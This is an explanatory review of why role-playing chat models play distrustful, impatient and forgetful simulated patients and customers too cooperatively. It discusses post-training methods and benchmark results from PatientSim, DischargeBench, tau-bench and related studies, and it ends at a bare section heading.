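# Why role-playing language models struggle with distrustful, impatient and forgetful personas, and whether safety and helpfulness training is to blame

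## What is a chat model asked to do when it plays a difficult person?

A chat model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a language model trained to answer people in conversation. It can also play a character, called a persona, that a user or developer describes in its instructions. Persona fidelity is how closely the model's behaviour matches that description. It is often poor for distrustful, impatient or forgetful personas, which models tend to play as more trusting, patient and informative than the role requires.

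In *PATIENTSIM* (Kyung, Chung and colleagues, 2025), a chat model plays an emergency-room patient. It receives a profile based on a real hospital record: age, occupation, allergies, past illnesses, current medication, the complaint that brought the patient in, and even the diagnosis. For a distrustful patient, the instructions also tell it to doubt the doctor's knowledge, question the doctor's intentions, refuse to answer questions that seem unnecessary, and cite friends or websites to contradict the doctor. The model then answers questions from a doctor, who may be a person or a second model.

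Suppose the record lists a blood thinner and a blood pressure tablet, and the doctor asks which medicines the patient takes. A faithful answer might be "Why? You people wrote it all down last time and nobody read it." An over-cooperative answer might be "I don't see why you need that, but I take warfarin every evening and lisinopril in the morning, and I never miss a dose." The second patient objects briefly, then answers in full and volunteers details the doctor didn't ask for.

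Researchers might call a persona negative if it is distrustful, impatient, irritable or hostile. Forgetfulness is not an emotion, so it needs a separate name, such as low recall. A character with low recall cannot reliably remember facts such as past illnesses or medication, and might describe a pill only as "a little white one, my wife does the box".

### How a developer makes a chat model

In pretraining, the first stage, the model processes a very large body of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training raises the probability of the token that actually follows, so this stage rewards only likeness to the text. The resulting base model is not yet good at conversation. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might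 continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy.

The base model has learned how documents usually continue, including how the people in them behave. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) quotes a passage that the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed. In it, David gives Linda a lukewarm reference for a job he secretly wants himself. The pretraining objective favours likely characters, whether they are kind or unkind. A model's base-model prior is the behaviour that its pretraining text makes likely.

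The training details of most commercial models are secret, but the Allen Institute for AI has published every stage of its Olmo 3 family. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, followed by 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" weighted towards mathematics, code and general knowledge. For the larger model, with 32 billion parameters, these two stages and a further one on long documents took about 47 days, and everything afterwards took about nine. The midtraining data deliberately include instructions and written-out reasoning, so even a base model of this generation has already been trained on some text that resembles an assistant's responses.

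Post-training is all the training that follows the base model, and it usually begins with instruction tuning. The developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to predict those answers token by token. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the pattern in 2022, used about 10,000 examples; the open Tülu 3 recipe of 2024 used about a million, most of them machine-written. Only the model's predictions of the answers are scored, so, as Lambert points out, the model does not learn to write the user's side of the conversation.

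Preference tuning works from comparisons. People, or models standing in for them, see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first uses these choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. Training fits the scores so that the probability of preferring answer $y_c$ to answer $y_r$ is

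$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The chat model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Because the score is only a stand-in for what people want, the developer also subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The best possible result of this trade-off has an exact form:

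$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability the model assigned to the answer before this stage, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The tuned behaviour therefore depends on both what the model already found likely and what the comparisons rewarded. Suppose $\beta=1$ and a suspicious answer starts out twice as likely as a cooperative one. If the reward model scores the cooperative answer two points higher, the odds shift in its favour by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, making it about 3.7 times as likely as the suspicious answer. If the reward model instead scores the suspicious answer two points higher for good acting, that answer ends up nearly fifteen times as likely as the cooperative one.

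Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same pairs but needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. It solves the formula above for $r$ and puts the result into the preference probability, which leaves a quantity to minimise on the chat model itself:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right).$$

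In words, the preferred answer has to gain more probability, relative to the starting model, than the rejected one.

Either method rewards whatever kinds of answers the judges preferred. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) names helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty and style as typical targets. Helpfulness training rewards accurate, complete and cooperative answers, while harmlessness training discourages harmful, hostile or deceptive output. Both can happen in the same stage, even in the same dataset, so a developer who skips preference tuning may lose both. Preference tuning also shapes how a model talks. Lambert credits RLHF with the warm, engaging tone that people now expect, and contrasts two replies to someone panicking about a presentation, one curt ("stop overthinking it") and the other sympathetic and full of advice.

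The last standard stage is reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a math problem or code that must pass a test. The model tries each problem many times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. On its own, this method rewards correct answers regardless of tone, but developers often combine it with other kinds of reward. The final round for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, combined checkable problems with reward models for general preferences.

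Training recipes have become more varied since then. For several 2026 models, including Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4, the developers trained a set of specialist models and then trained one final model to absorb their skills. The four stages still describe the kinds of training used, but nobody outside the company behind a current commercial model can say exactly which training affected which behaviour.

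### The default assistant persona and refusal

A chat model with no assigned character plays the default assistant persona, a polite and helpful character. According to Marks and colleagues, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines this one.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tried to locate the default assistant persona inside three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They then averaged the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while writing) for each role, and did the same for its ordinary answers. The direction along which the roles differed most ran from fantastical characters to roles like evaluator and consultant, and the default assistant was almost at the evaluator and consultant end.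 On a scale from 0 to 1 between the two most extreme roles, it was 0.03 from that end.

A second run, which used character traits instead of roles, is more relevant to difficult people. In Llama 3.3 70B, the five traits most similar to the default assistant included "patient", "diplomatic" and "supportive", and the five least similar included "petty" and "sarcastic". An irritable character is therefore some distance from that model's default, but the model may still be able to play one. The same models produced enough passable answers as narcissists and zealots for Lu and colleagues to measure those roles.

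Developers train chat models to decline some requests, such as help with building a weapon. In role-play, a model can also refuse by dropping the character to object to it. Lu and colleagues sorted answers into three groups. In the first, the model took on the role fully. In the second, it still called itself an AI but showed some of the role's attributes. For example, a model playing a lawyer might explain that it is a language model and then offer legal advice. In the third, it refused or never took up the role.

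A character's refusal can be mistaken for the model's. A distrustful patient who won't answer a question about alcohol is doing what the persona demands, and the model has not refused anything. The model can also fail to play the persona without refusing. The over-cooperative patient with the warfarin never leaves the role, so a count of refusals would miss that failure.

### How a persona prompt works

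Software around a chat model labels every message with one of three roles. The system message holds standing instructions, the user messages hold what the person types, and the assistant messages hold the model's replies. A template joins them into one long string of tokens that ends with a marker opening the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. Lambert's example of a system message is an instruction to be a friendly chatbot that always answers like a pirate. Such a persona is only text at the start of the string, and it changes which continuations are likely.

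When a chat model simulates a difficult patient, the doctor takes the user's turns and the model speaks as the patient in the assistant's turns. Post-training has rewarded the model for answering questions well in those turns, but the persona requires it to answer them badly.

The instructions can also conflict. In their prompt, Kyung and colleagues instruct the model to set aside any awareness of being an AI and to stay consistent with the patient's record, but they also allow the patient to play down medical information, exaggerate it or decline to answer where the personality calls for that. The model has to choose which instruction to follow for each question. The conflict is sharper for patients with low recall, who should forget diagnoses, operations and even current medication, although the same prompt lists all of them a few lines earlier. Human actors manage a similar problem when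 they work from a script.

### Who needs difficult simulated people

Medical schools have long hired actors, known as standardised patients, to play patients for students, but actors are expensive and not always available. Steenstra, Nouraei and Bickmore (2025), in *Scaffolding Empathy*, describe the same shortage in counselling. They cite a review of 28 training programmes for motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that guides patients to talk about changing their behaviour. Half of the programmes used role-play, and only 18% used actors. Their system simulates people with alcohol problems, and they consider resistant and deceptive patients crucial to good training.

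Developers of medical AI test their systems on simulated patients. A system that acts as a doctor has to draw information out of people, and a simulated patient who volunteers everything makes the system look better at this than it is.

Developers also test and train customer service systems and general chat assistants with a user simulator, a model that plays the customer or user. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* that conversations with real people are hard to get in quantity, while simulated ones are cheap. Developers usually tell a chat model to play a user, sometimes with a persona line such as "Be Impatient: Expect fast, to-the-point answers". Real users rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated, so an assistant tested without such behaviour will first encounter it after release.

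Fiction needs difficult people because a villain who keeps being reasonable ruins the story. Social researchers use persona prompts to simulate whole populations. Any real population includes people who distrust the interviewer or want the survey to end, so a simulation that leaves them out will give skewed answers.

### The candidate explanations

More than one of the following may be true at once.

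Harmlessness training and the habit of refusal may have made models unlikely to be hostile or withholding, even when a role calls for it. Kyung and colleagues suggest safety measures of this kind as a possible cause. Helpfulness training may have made models too agreeable and forthcoming to play other kinds of people convincingly, and Steenstra and colleagues give a similar explanation for why resistant patients are hard to simulate. Base models may already tend to produce cooperative characters because of the text they were trained on, in which case the gap would exist before post-training. Alternatively, the test may be at fault, either because the prompt contains incompatible instructions or because the LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output against a rubric, scores the performance incorrectly.

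## Which personas do simulated patients get wrong?

In PatientSim, an emergency-room simulator by Kyung and colleagues, eight chat models played the same range of patients. On average, they had the most trouble playing distrustful and impatient patients, somewhat less with forgetful ones, and almost none with frightened ones. But the models differed widely, with three receiving the highest possible score for distrust and one scoring close to the bottom.

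### How PatientSim builds a patient

Kyung and colleagues based their simulated patients on the records of 170 people who had come to one Boston hospital's emergency department with a heart attack, pneumonia, a urinary tract infection, a blocked intestine or a stroke. A doctor can often suspect these conditions from conversation alone, which matters because a simulated patient cannot have a blood test. Each patient's profile has 24 items. Some, such as age and current medication, came from the hospital's data tables, and a language model extracted others from the discharge notes. The model filled in plausible everyday details, such as exercise or occupation, where these were missing.

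Each record then gets a persona, which varies along four axes. The personality is neutral, distrustful, impatient, overanxious, overly positive or verbose. The patient's English is basic, intermediate or advanced, and their recall of medical history is high or low. All combinations of these three axes give 36 personas. The fourth axis, confusion, adds only one more, a highly confused patient who is otherwise neutral, with intermediate English and high recall. Two physicians tried the other combinations and found that confusion obscured the rest of the persona.

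The instructions for each personality are a short list of behaviours. An impatient patient should show irritation at delays, small talk, and conversation that drags or repeats itself, and should demand quick, plain answers. An overanxious patient should describe minor discomforts as severe and keep voicing fears of a deadly illness and asking for reassurance. An overly positive patient should stay cheerful and underreport symptoms, even serious ones. A patient with high recall should get every documented detail right.

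Thirteen general rules apply to every persona. One is to match the tone to the personality and make the personality distinct. Another is to avoid an exaggerated tone, so a model that plays distrust as mild scepticism is arguably following its instructions. The patient must also reveal details gradually and not volunteer everything. The prompt ends with a reminder of the persona, such as "a patient who questions the doctor's expertise", and a limit of three sentences per reply, or eight for verbose patients.

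GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, plays the doctor. Its prompt describes the doctor as "kind and patient" and tells it to ask one concise question at a time, rephrase gently and offer reassurance. Such an agreeable doctor may have made impatience harder to show, because the impatient persona reacts mainly to delay, repetition and small talk, and a concise doctor gives it little of these to react to. A frightened patient, by contrast, can bring up a fear of dying in reply to any question. The choice of doctor can't explain why only some of the eight models showed impatience, since they all faced the same one.

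For the persona test, Kyung and colleagues used 108 of the 170 records and assigned the 37 personas at random. An LLM judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each finished conversation together with the persona description and rated its agreement with several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). One statement was that the conversation reflected the patient's personality consistently and accurately. Separate statements covered language, recall, confusion and overall realism. Gemini 2.5 Flash also played one of the eight patients, so some of the conversations it rated were its own.

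### The scores

The eight models date from 2024 and 2025, and all had been through post-training. Llama is Meta's family of models and Qwen is Alibaba's. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B is a Llama model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained further on the output of its own reasoning model. The number before the B in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Distrustful | Impatient | Overanxious | Overly positive | Low recall | High recall |
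|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.00 | 3.76 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.31 | 3.98 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.76 | 2.76 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.59 | 3.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 4.00 | 3.41 | 4.00 | 3.94 | 2.92 | 3.94 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.71 | 2.18 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.25 | 4.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.88 | 3.94 | 3.57 | 4.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.71 | 3.29 | 4.00 | 3.94 | 3.25 | 4.00 |
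| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.24 | 3.18 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.43 | 3.98 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.88 | 1.94 | 4.00 | 3.62 | 2.67 | 3.98 |
| Mean of the eight | 2.91 | 3.07 | 3.99 | 3.93 | 3.25 | 3.98 |

As neutral patients, all eight scored 4.00.

The samples are small. Every distrust and impatience score works out as a whole number of points divided by 17, which implies 17 conversations per model for each of these personas, and Kyung and colleagues ran each conversation once. The difference between 2.71 and 2.76 is therefore one point in one conversation, which is too small to be meaningful. The difference between 1.71 and 4.00 is meaningful, because a model that averages 4.00 must have a perfect score in all 17 conversations, while Qwen2.5 72B, which averaged 1.71, can have had at most four perfect scores.

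The problem with distrustful and impatient patients is better described as one with patients who are unpleasant to the doctor than as one with negative emotions, which is how Kyung and colleagues describe it. Dread is about as negative as an emotion gets, yet seven of the eight models scored a perfect 4.00 on overanxious patients. An overanxious patient is miserable but wants the doctor's help and keeps asking for it.

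The overly positive patient has to misinform the doctor, which helpfulness training hardly rewards, yet the models averaged 3.93 on this persona. When Llama 3.3 70B played the patient, the GPT-4o mini doctor ended each consultation with a list of five possible diagnoses. The list contained the right one for 71% of neutral patients but only 38% of overly positive ones. So at least one chat model can badly mislead a doctor when the persona is cheerful. This counts against the simplest form of the helpfulness explanation, in which training leaves models unable to give a poor answer. Training may still have made them too agreeable to be rude to the person asking.

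### Some models have no gap on distrust

Distrust scores varied too much between models for the mean of 2.91 to describe any of them well. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and the DeepSeek model scored 4.00, while the other five averaged 2.26. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen2.5 72B did slightly worse than the 7B version, and Llama 3.1 70B scored 2.71 while its successor, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 4.00. The problem is therefore not inherent to chat models. Clinicians who talked with Llama 3.3's patients also rated them highly, and some found a few of them too irritable.

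Even a perfect score for distrust may largely reflect tone. In an exchange that Kyung and colleagues use to illustrate their distrustful patient, the doctor asks about sleep and appetite. The patient reports no significant change in either, volunteers some dizziness, and only then asks why the doctor wants to know. The persona prompt includes an instruction to refuse questions that seem unnecessary, but this patient answers and then complains, much like the patient with the warfarin.

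The diagnoses also suggest that the distrustful patients withheld little. With Llama 3.3 playing the patients, the GPT-4o mini doctor listed the right condition for 65% of distrustful patients and 71% of neutral ones. There were 17 distrustful patients, so one more correct diagnosis would have closed the gap. Human clinicians, who submitted up to three diagnoses each, managed 71% with distrustful patients and 83% with neutral ones, a difference of about two conversations. Diagnosis is a weak test of withholding, though, because it depends mostly on current symptoms, which even a suspicious person in an emergency room has good reason to describe. Asking about alcohol, missed doses or past treatment would better show whether the patient was holding back.

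### Low recall looks like a different problem

Models fail more uniformly at playing forgetful patients than distrustful ones. No model reached 4.00 on low recall and none fell below 2.67, whereas distrust scores spanned almost the whole scale. The two failures also tend to occur in different models. GPT-4o mini had the best low-recall score of the eight but a mediocre distrust score. The DeepSeek model had a perfect distrust score but the second-worst score on low recall.

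Across the eight models, the correlation between distrust and impatience scores is 0.87, so a model that did well on one usually did well on the other. The correlation between distrust and low recall is only 0.22. Eight models are too few to estimate either correlation precisely, but the difference suggests that distrust and impatience share a cause and that low recall has an at least partly different one.

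One possible reason models struggle to play forgetful patients is that the prompt lists the history the patient has to forget. A distrustful patient, by contrast, can know everything in the record and decline to share it. Harmlessness training seems an unlikely cause, since forgetting an operation isn't hostile. Helpfulness training is more plausible, because a forgetful patient has to give vague or wrong answers to questions that the model could answer exactly.

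### Training as a suspected cause

Kyung and colleagues write in the main text that the trouble with distrust and impatience "may stem from safety measures in LLMs to avoid harmful responses". In an appendix, where they also try to explain the DeepSeek model's weakness on low recall and confusion, they extend the suspicion to "training strategies that prioritize accurate, helpful responses or emphasize safety". Many later discussions of difficult personas start from some version of this idea, but Kyung and colleagues present it as a guess and did not test it.

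The study doesn't test whether safety or helpfulness training is to blame, because none of its eight models was a base model and no two differed only in how much of that training they had received. Its scores also don't separate models that dropped the role to object from models that stayed in it but were too nice, and refusal habits would be a strange explanation for the second failure.

The three perfect scores show that safety and helpfulness training is not enough on its own to spoil the distrustful persona. Google and Meta both train their chat models for safety and helpfulness, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B still played distrust well. Such training could still be to blame in the five models that did badly, if their developers went about it differently, but these scores can't establish that.

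### Is a quiet patient harder to play?

Dollis, Brito and colleagues (2025), in *When Avatars Have Personality*, found the same problem with distrust but suspect a different cause. They built virtual patients who speak Brazilian Portuguese and meet physicians through a virtual-reality headset. Each patient's prompt contains general rules for staying in character, a life story, a personality, and the facts of the disease. The five personalities each combine a level of talkativeness with a mood: introverted and irritable, introverted and distrustful, introverted and calm, extroverted and anxious, or extroverted and confident.

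Only four physicians took part in the headset study, so Dollis and colleagues also generated 500 consultations without human participants. They crossed the five personalities with five diseases and ran each pairing 20 times. The doctor's six lines were scripted, and a model generated the patient's replies. GPT-4o then rated each of the 3,000 replies twice from 1 to 5, once for how well it matched the assigned personality and once for how well it matched a wrong one picked at random. A well-played patient should score high on the first rating and low on the second.

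| Personality | Score for its own personality | Score for a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Extroverted and anxious | 4.65 | 2.21 |
| Extroverted and confident | 4.39 | 2.49 |
| Introverted and irritable | 3.04 | 3.08 |
| Introverted and distrustful | 1.92 | 3.18 |

The judge could not tell the irritable patient from a random alternative. The distrustful patient did worse, with replies that fitted a wrong personality better than its own. However, the patients' replies matched their assigned disease in 87.5% of turns. Dollis and colleagues name GPT-4o mini as the patient in the headset sessions but do not say which model played the patient in the scripted consultations.

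Their explanation is that distrust and irritation are hard to convey in few words, so a patient who answers in half a sentence gives the judge little evidence of mood. They call this a "realism-verbosity paradox", an idea that came from the physicians' reports. Each physician met two patients, an extroverted, anxious woman with acid reflux and an introverted, calm man with dengue fever. The quiet man kept to his role, but two of the four physicians said the illusion broke "in many moments", and three of the four found the talkative woman more human.

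The idea is reasonable, but the design cannot test it. Both personalities that failed were introverted and both that did well were extroverted, so either brevity or hostility could be responsible. The quiet, calm patient might have helped to separate the two effects, but Dollis and colleagues give no judge's score for him. The physicians did recognise his character easily, rating him 4.5 out of 5 for introversion and a unanimous 5 for calm. A quiet persona can therefore come across, although calm is probably the easiest mood to convey by saying little. A distrustful patient who rants at length about the pharmaceutical industry would have been a more useful addition.

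PatientSim's results make brevity look less important. All its personalities except the verbose one had the same three-sentence limit, and within that limit some models scored 4.00 on distrust while others scored below 2. Llama 3.3's distrustful patients used roughly 35 words a turn and its neutral ones roughly 23, so the distrustful patients are not a fair comparison for a patient told to say little. Its impatient patients are a better comparison, because they used only about 26 words a turn and still scored 4.00.

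The score of 1.92 also fits badly with the explanation that short replies merely hid the patient's mood. If that were so, the right and wrong personalities should have scored about equally, as they did for the irritable patient. A score well below that of a random alternative suggests that the replies conveyed a recognisable but wrong personality, as over-cooperation would. The script may have contributed, since the prompt has this patient question the doctor's recommendations, and a doctor with six fixed lines cannot react to being challenged.

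The physicians never met the distrustful or the irritable patient, so no human checked these results. The LLM judge gave the anxious personality 4.65, but the physicians' ratings of the anxious woman's anxiety ranged from 1 to 5 and averaged 3.0, which is a reason for some caution about the high scores for fear as well. Models may be playing fear in a way that other models recognise more readily than people do.

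### Patients in two benchmarks from 2026

Two medical benchmarks from 2026 use simulated patients with personas like PatientSim's. Both test current models as the clinician but use models from 2024 to play the patients.

*GPAGENTBENCH-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests 16 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, as general practitioners who must question, examine, treat or refer a patient. GPT-4o mini always plays the patient. Two senior physicians read 32 complete dialogues and judged, yes or no, whether the patient's behaviour reflected its assigned persona. They said yes for 87.5%, and their agreement was high (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Chen and colleagues conclude that the simulator reliably plays its challenging personas and does not default to a cooperative patient.

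That conclusion goes too far for distrust. Half of the audit's 32 dialogues used a standard persona and half used a challenging one, which meant low recall, disorientation or both. GPT-4o mini plays these traits well. In PatientSim it had the highest low-recall score of the eight models and scored 3.88 for confusion, but only 2.76 for both distrust and impatience. The audit is therefore consistent with the earlier scores, but it did not test the two personas that the model played poorly. The 87.5% adherence figure also covers both halves of the sample. If all the failures were among the challenging patients, adherence there would be 75%.

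*DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tests distrust more directly. A model plays an educator who explains to patients leaving hospital what was wrong with them, which new medicines to take and when to come back. The 320 patients are spread evenly over five personalities: neutral, anxious, distrustful, highly conscientious and minimising (the patient who insists everything is fine). The distrustful patient challenges the educator's expertise, refuses questions that feel intrusive, trusts friends and the internet more, and takes routine questions as signs of incompetence or a hidden agenda.

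Jang and colleagues chose Llama 3.3 70B to play the patient, one of the three models with a perfect distrust score in PatientSim. A second model, Qwen3.5 9B, checks every turn for problems such as drifting out of the role or contradicting the profile. It intervenes only with the patient, not the educator. For a small lapse it adds a correction to the patient's next prompt, and for a severe one it discards the reply and has the patient try again.

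After the conversation, Jang and colleagues remove the clinical facts from the patient's prompt, so that it can only know what the educator taught it. The patient then answers six open questions about its diagnosis, treatment and follow-up, and an LLM judge scores the answers from 0 to 1. With all eight educators, distrustful patients had the lowest comprehension scores and anxious patients the second lowest. With GPT-5.5, the best educator overall, the score fell from 0.80 for neutral patients to 0.53 for distrustful ones. When Llama 3.3 70B was itself the educator, the score fell from 0.55 to 0.29. With five of the eight educators, distrustful patients scored below 0.5, mostly because they could not restate their own diagnosis.

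In this set-up, simulated distrust changed the outcome for every system tested as well as the patient's tone, which is what a developer would want from a difficult patient. How it did so is less clear. The patient keeps its personality during the quiz, so a character who refuses intrusive questions may also give grudging answers and lose marks without having learned any less. The educators covered nearly as much of the weighted topic checklist with distrustful patients as with others. GPT-5.5 covered 64% with them and 73% with the minimisers, its best group. Anxious patients lowered comprehension too, so part of the drop may come from any patient who keeps pulling the conversation away from the lesson.

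Two emergency physicians also talked with 48 of these patients and rated them on personality, education, health literacy, recall and medical coherence. In at least 91% of ratings on each criterion, they agreed or strongly agreed that the patient was faithful. Personality drew the most disagreement, at 8%. This weakness was small, but it remained even with a model that plays distrust well and a second model correcting it.

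## Do simulated customers and users show the same gap?

Simulated customers tend to be more polite, more forthcoming and more persistent than real ones. The evidence is better than for simulated patients, because several researchers have compared models directly with people. But most of their prompts didn't describe a difficult customer, so the results mainly show how a chat model plays a person whose temper is unspecified.

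### How people and models play the same customer

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares human and simulated customers on τ-bench, which tests AI agents on customer service for an airline and a shop. Each task gives the customer a goal, such as returning an air purifier, and a few facts. The agent can look up and change records, and at the end a program checks whether the database is in the right state. Normally a second model plays the customer. Zhou and colleagues instead recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. They also had 31 models play the same customers with the same agent.

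They compared people and models on communication style, how much information customers gave and when, how they handled uncertainty, and how they reacted when something went wrong. Most of the measures count words or patterns. A message is polite, for example, if it contains something like "please", "thanks" or "sorry". If a model's rate on a measure is $M$ and the human rate is $H$, the similarity score is

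$$100\times\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}.$$

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, while people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of about 48. Zhou and colleagues averaged scores like this with one for how often the agent succeeded and one for how customers rated it, producing an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on this index. Groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7.

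People were much terser than GPT-4o. They used three words or fewer in 29.0% of their messages, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. When the agent in the air purifier task asked for a name, a ZIP code and an order number, the human customer typed only a name and a ZIP code. GPT-4o gave both in full sentences, said it didn't remember the order number, and later thanked the agent. It needed three turns, while the person needed eight.

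In an airline task, the agent pulled up the wrong booking. The human customer wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. The customer played by GPT-4o apologised for not knowing the right number and asked the agent to add three bags to a booking for a different trip.

The word counts give less support to the claim that simulators lack frustration. On a subset of 50 tasks, emotional words appeared in 1.3% of both people's and GPT-5 mini's messages. The counts also cover all messages, not just those that follow a mistake by the agent. Real customers may show annoyance mainly by writing shorter messages and refusing to move on, which counting emotional words will miss.

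Zhou and colleagues' participants were also playing a role, with no money or air purifier at stake, but comparisons with records of real customers show a similar gap. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) reports that simulated users were politer and hedged more than real ones, who were blunter and more emotional about failed service and deliveries. In *TRACER* (2026), information overload was a reason for judging customers simulated by Gemini and Doubao models non-human in 78% to 87% of cases.

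### Why an easy customer raises the score

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Early disclosure probably explains much of the difference. To process a return, the agent has to find the account, identify the order, learn what the customer wants, check the policy and get confirmation. When a customer volunteers a correct detail, the agent doesn't have to remember to ask for it or risk getting a wrong or partial answer.

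Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found signs of this in a separate study, in which people in four countries tried 18 of the shop tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with real users and 45 with simulated users, and judged who was at fault. They blamed the user in 62.2% of the failures with real users and 40.0% of those with simulated users. They blamed the agent in 24.5% of the failures with real users and 48.9% of those with simulated users. Real users misunderstood things, left things out and followed only part of their instructions.

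Simulated customers' lack of frustration could also raise the agent's score. The standard simulated customer stops only when its request has been met, whereas a frustrated person may leave before the agent changes the record, which the benchmark would count as a failure.

Politeness by itself is a weaker explanation, because the program that checks the database doesn't assess tone. Seshadri and colleagues found polite words in 39.2% of simulated messages and 19.9% of human ones. When they told the simulator to use such words at most once or twice per conversation, the agent's success rate fell from 50.0% to 46.7%, a difference of three conversations if they again ran each of the 18 tasks five times. Politeness may still matter as a sign of something else, since a customer who thanks the agent is probably also inclined to accept its proposals. None of these studies varied disclosure, frustration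 and politeness separately, so we can only guess at their relative importance.

Some tasks looked harder with simulated users than with real ones. On the tasks where the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants. Some of that difference is a selection effect. Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks by their simulated results, so a task where the agent failed all five runs by bad luck landed in the hardest group and would have looked easier with almost any new set of users.

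More capable models have not closed the gap. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded 82.4% to 84.4% of the time when GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash played the customer. The paper gives a success rate of 63.6% with human customers, the same figure Zhou and colleagues measured with the older GPT-5.2 agent. If *MIMESIS* reused that measurement, part of the larger gap may come from the better agent.

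Two small Qwen3.5 models instead lowered the agent's success rate by about 15 points. But a lower success rate is poor evidence that a simulated customer is realistically difficult, because the agent also fails when the customer loses track of the task. Zhou and colleagues suspect this happened with the specialised simulators that scored below people in their own study.

### Customers who were going to leave

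In τ-bench, the task tells the simulated customer what to want, such as a refund. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) studies people who were deciding for themselves whether to pay. It uses 2,790 chats between an AI sales agent and parents using a Chinese matchmaking service for their adult children, 793 of which ended in a payment.

Chen stopped 374 of these chats at up to three points, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through. At each point, a Claude model received the real conversation so far and a profile of the parent, then wrote the parent's next message. An LLM judge rated the willingness shown in both the real next message and the simulated one as resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) or deciding (4). The simulated score minus the real score measures how much more willing the simulated parent was than the real one.

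The simulator's average error was +0.09 for parents who eventually paid and +0.40 for those who didn't. Among the non-buyers, 25.1% of the real messages were resistant, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. The parent was considering the purchase in 21.9% of the real messages and 40.1% of the simulated ones. Where one real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated parent asked how much it cost. The share of messages close to a purchase was 4.3% in both, so the simulator overstated non-buyers' interest but not how often they came close to buying. A DeepSeek model in the same role produced almost the same errors.

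Chen argues that the simulator is about right for customers who stay interested but wrong for those who lose interest. If it were instead uniformly too polite, every customer would seem somewhat warmer, and a researcher could correct for that by subtracting a constant. The error Chen describes would be worse for a company testing a sales agent, because it would affect the customers the company most needs to learn about.

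Chen's next experiment seems to support this. Chen added to the prompt that real parents may be uninterested, stall, get impatient or not answer. The overall error fell from +0.24 to −0.04, but the difference between the two groups stayed almost the same, with non-buyers at +0.10 and buyers at −0.19. Chen concludes that the model had learned to act uninterested but had not learned which parents should act that way.

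The problem with this argument is that the simulator never knows who will pay, and the conversation so far may not reveal it. Suppose half the parents with a certain chat history are about to leave and half are about to stay. A perfect simulator would produce a departing parent half the time. It would look too willing compared with the parents who left and too reluctant compared with those who stayed, even though it had made no mistake. The new instructions also lowered both groups' scores by nearly the same amount, about 0.3, as a uniform shift would. Chen could have tested this by asking people to read the same histories and write the next message.

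Two of Chen's other results do not depend on knowing the outcome. First, the overall error was +0.24, which shows that the simulated parents were too willing on average. Second, the error varied with what the sales agent had just done. After a sales pitch, 75.2% of simulated parents' messages were in the considering stage, compared with 45.3% of real parents' messages. After a neutral question, the figures were 4.7% and 3.5%. The bias was largest when a real person had something to resist.

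### Training an assistant on agreeable users

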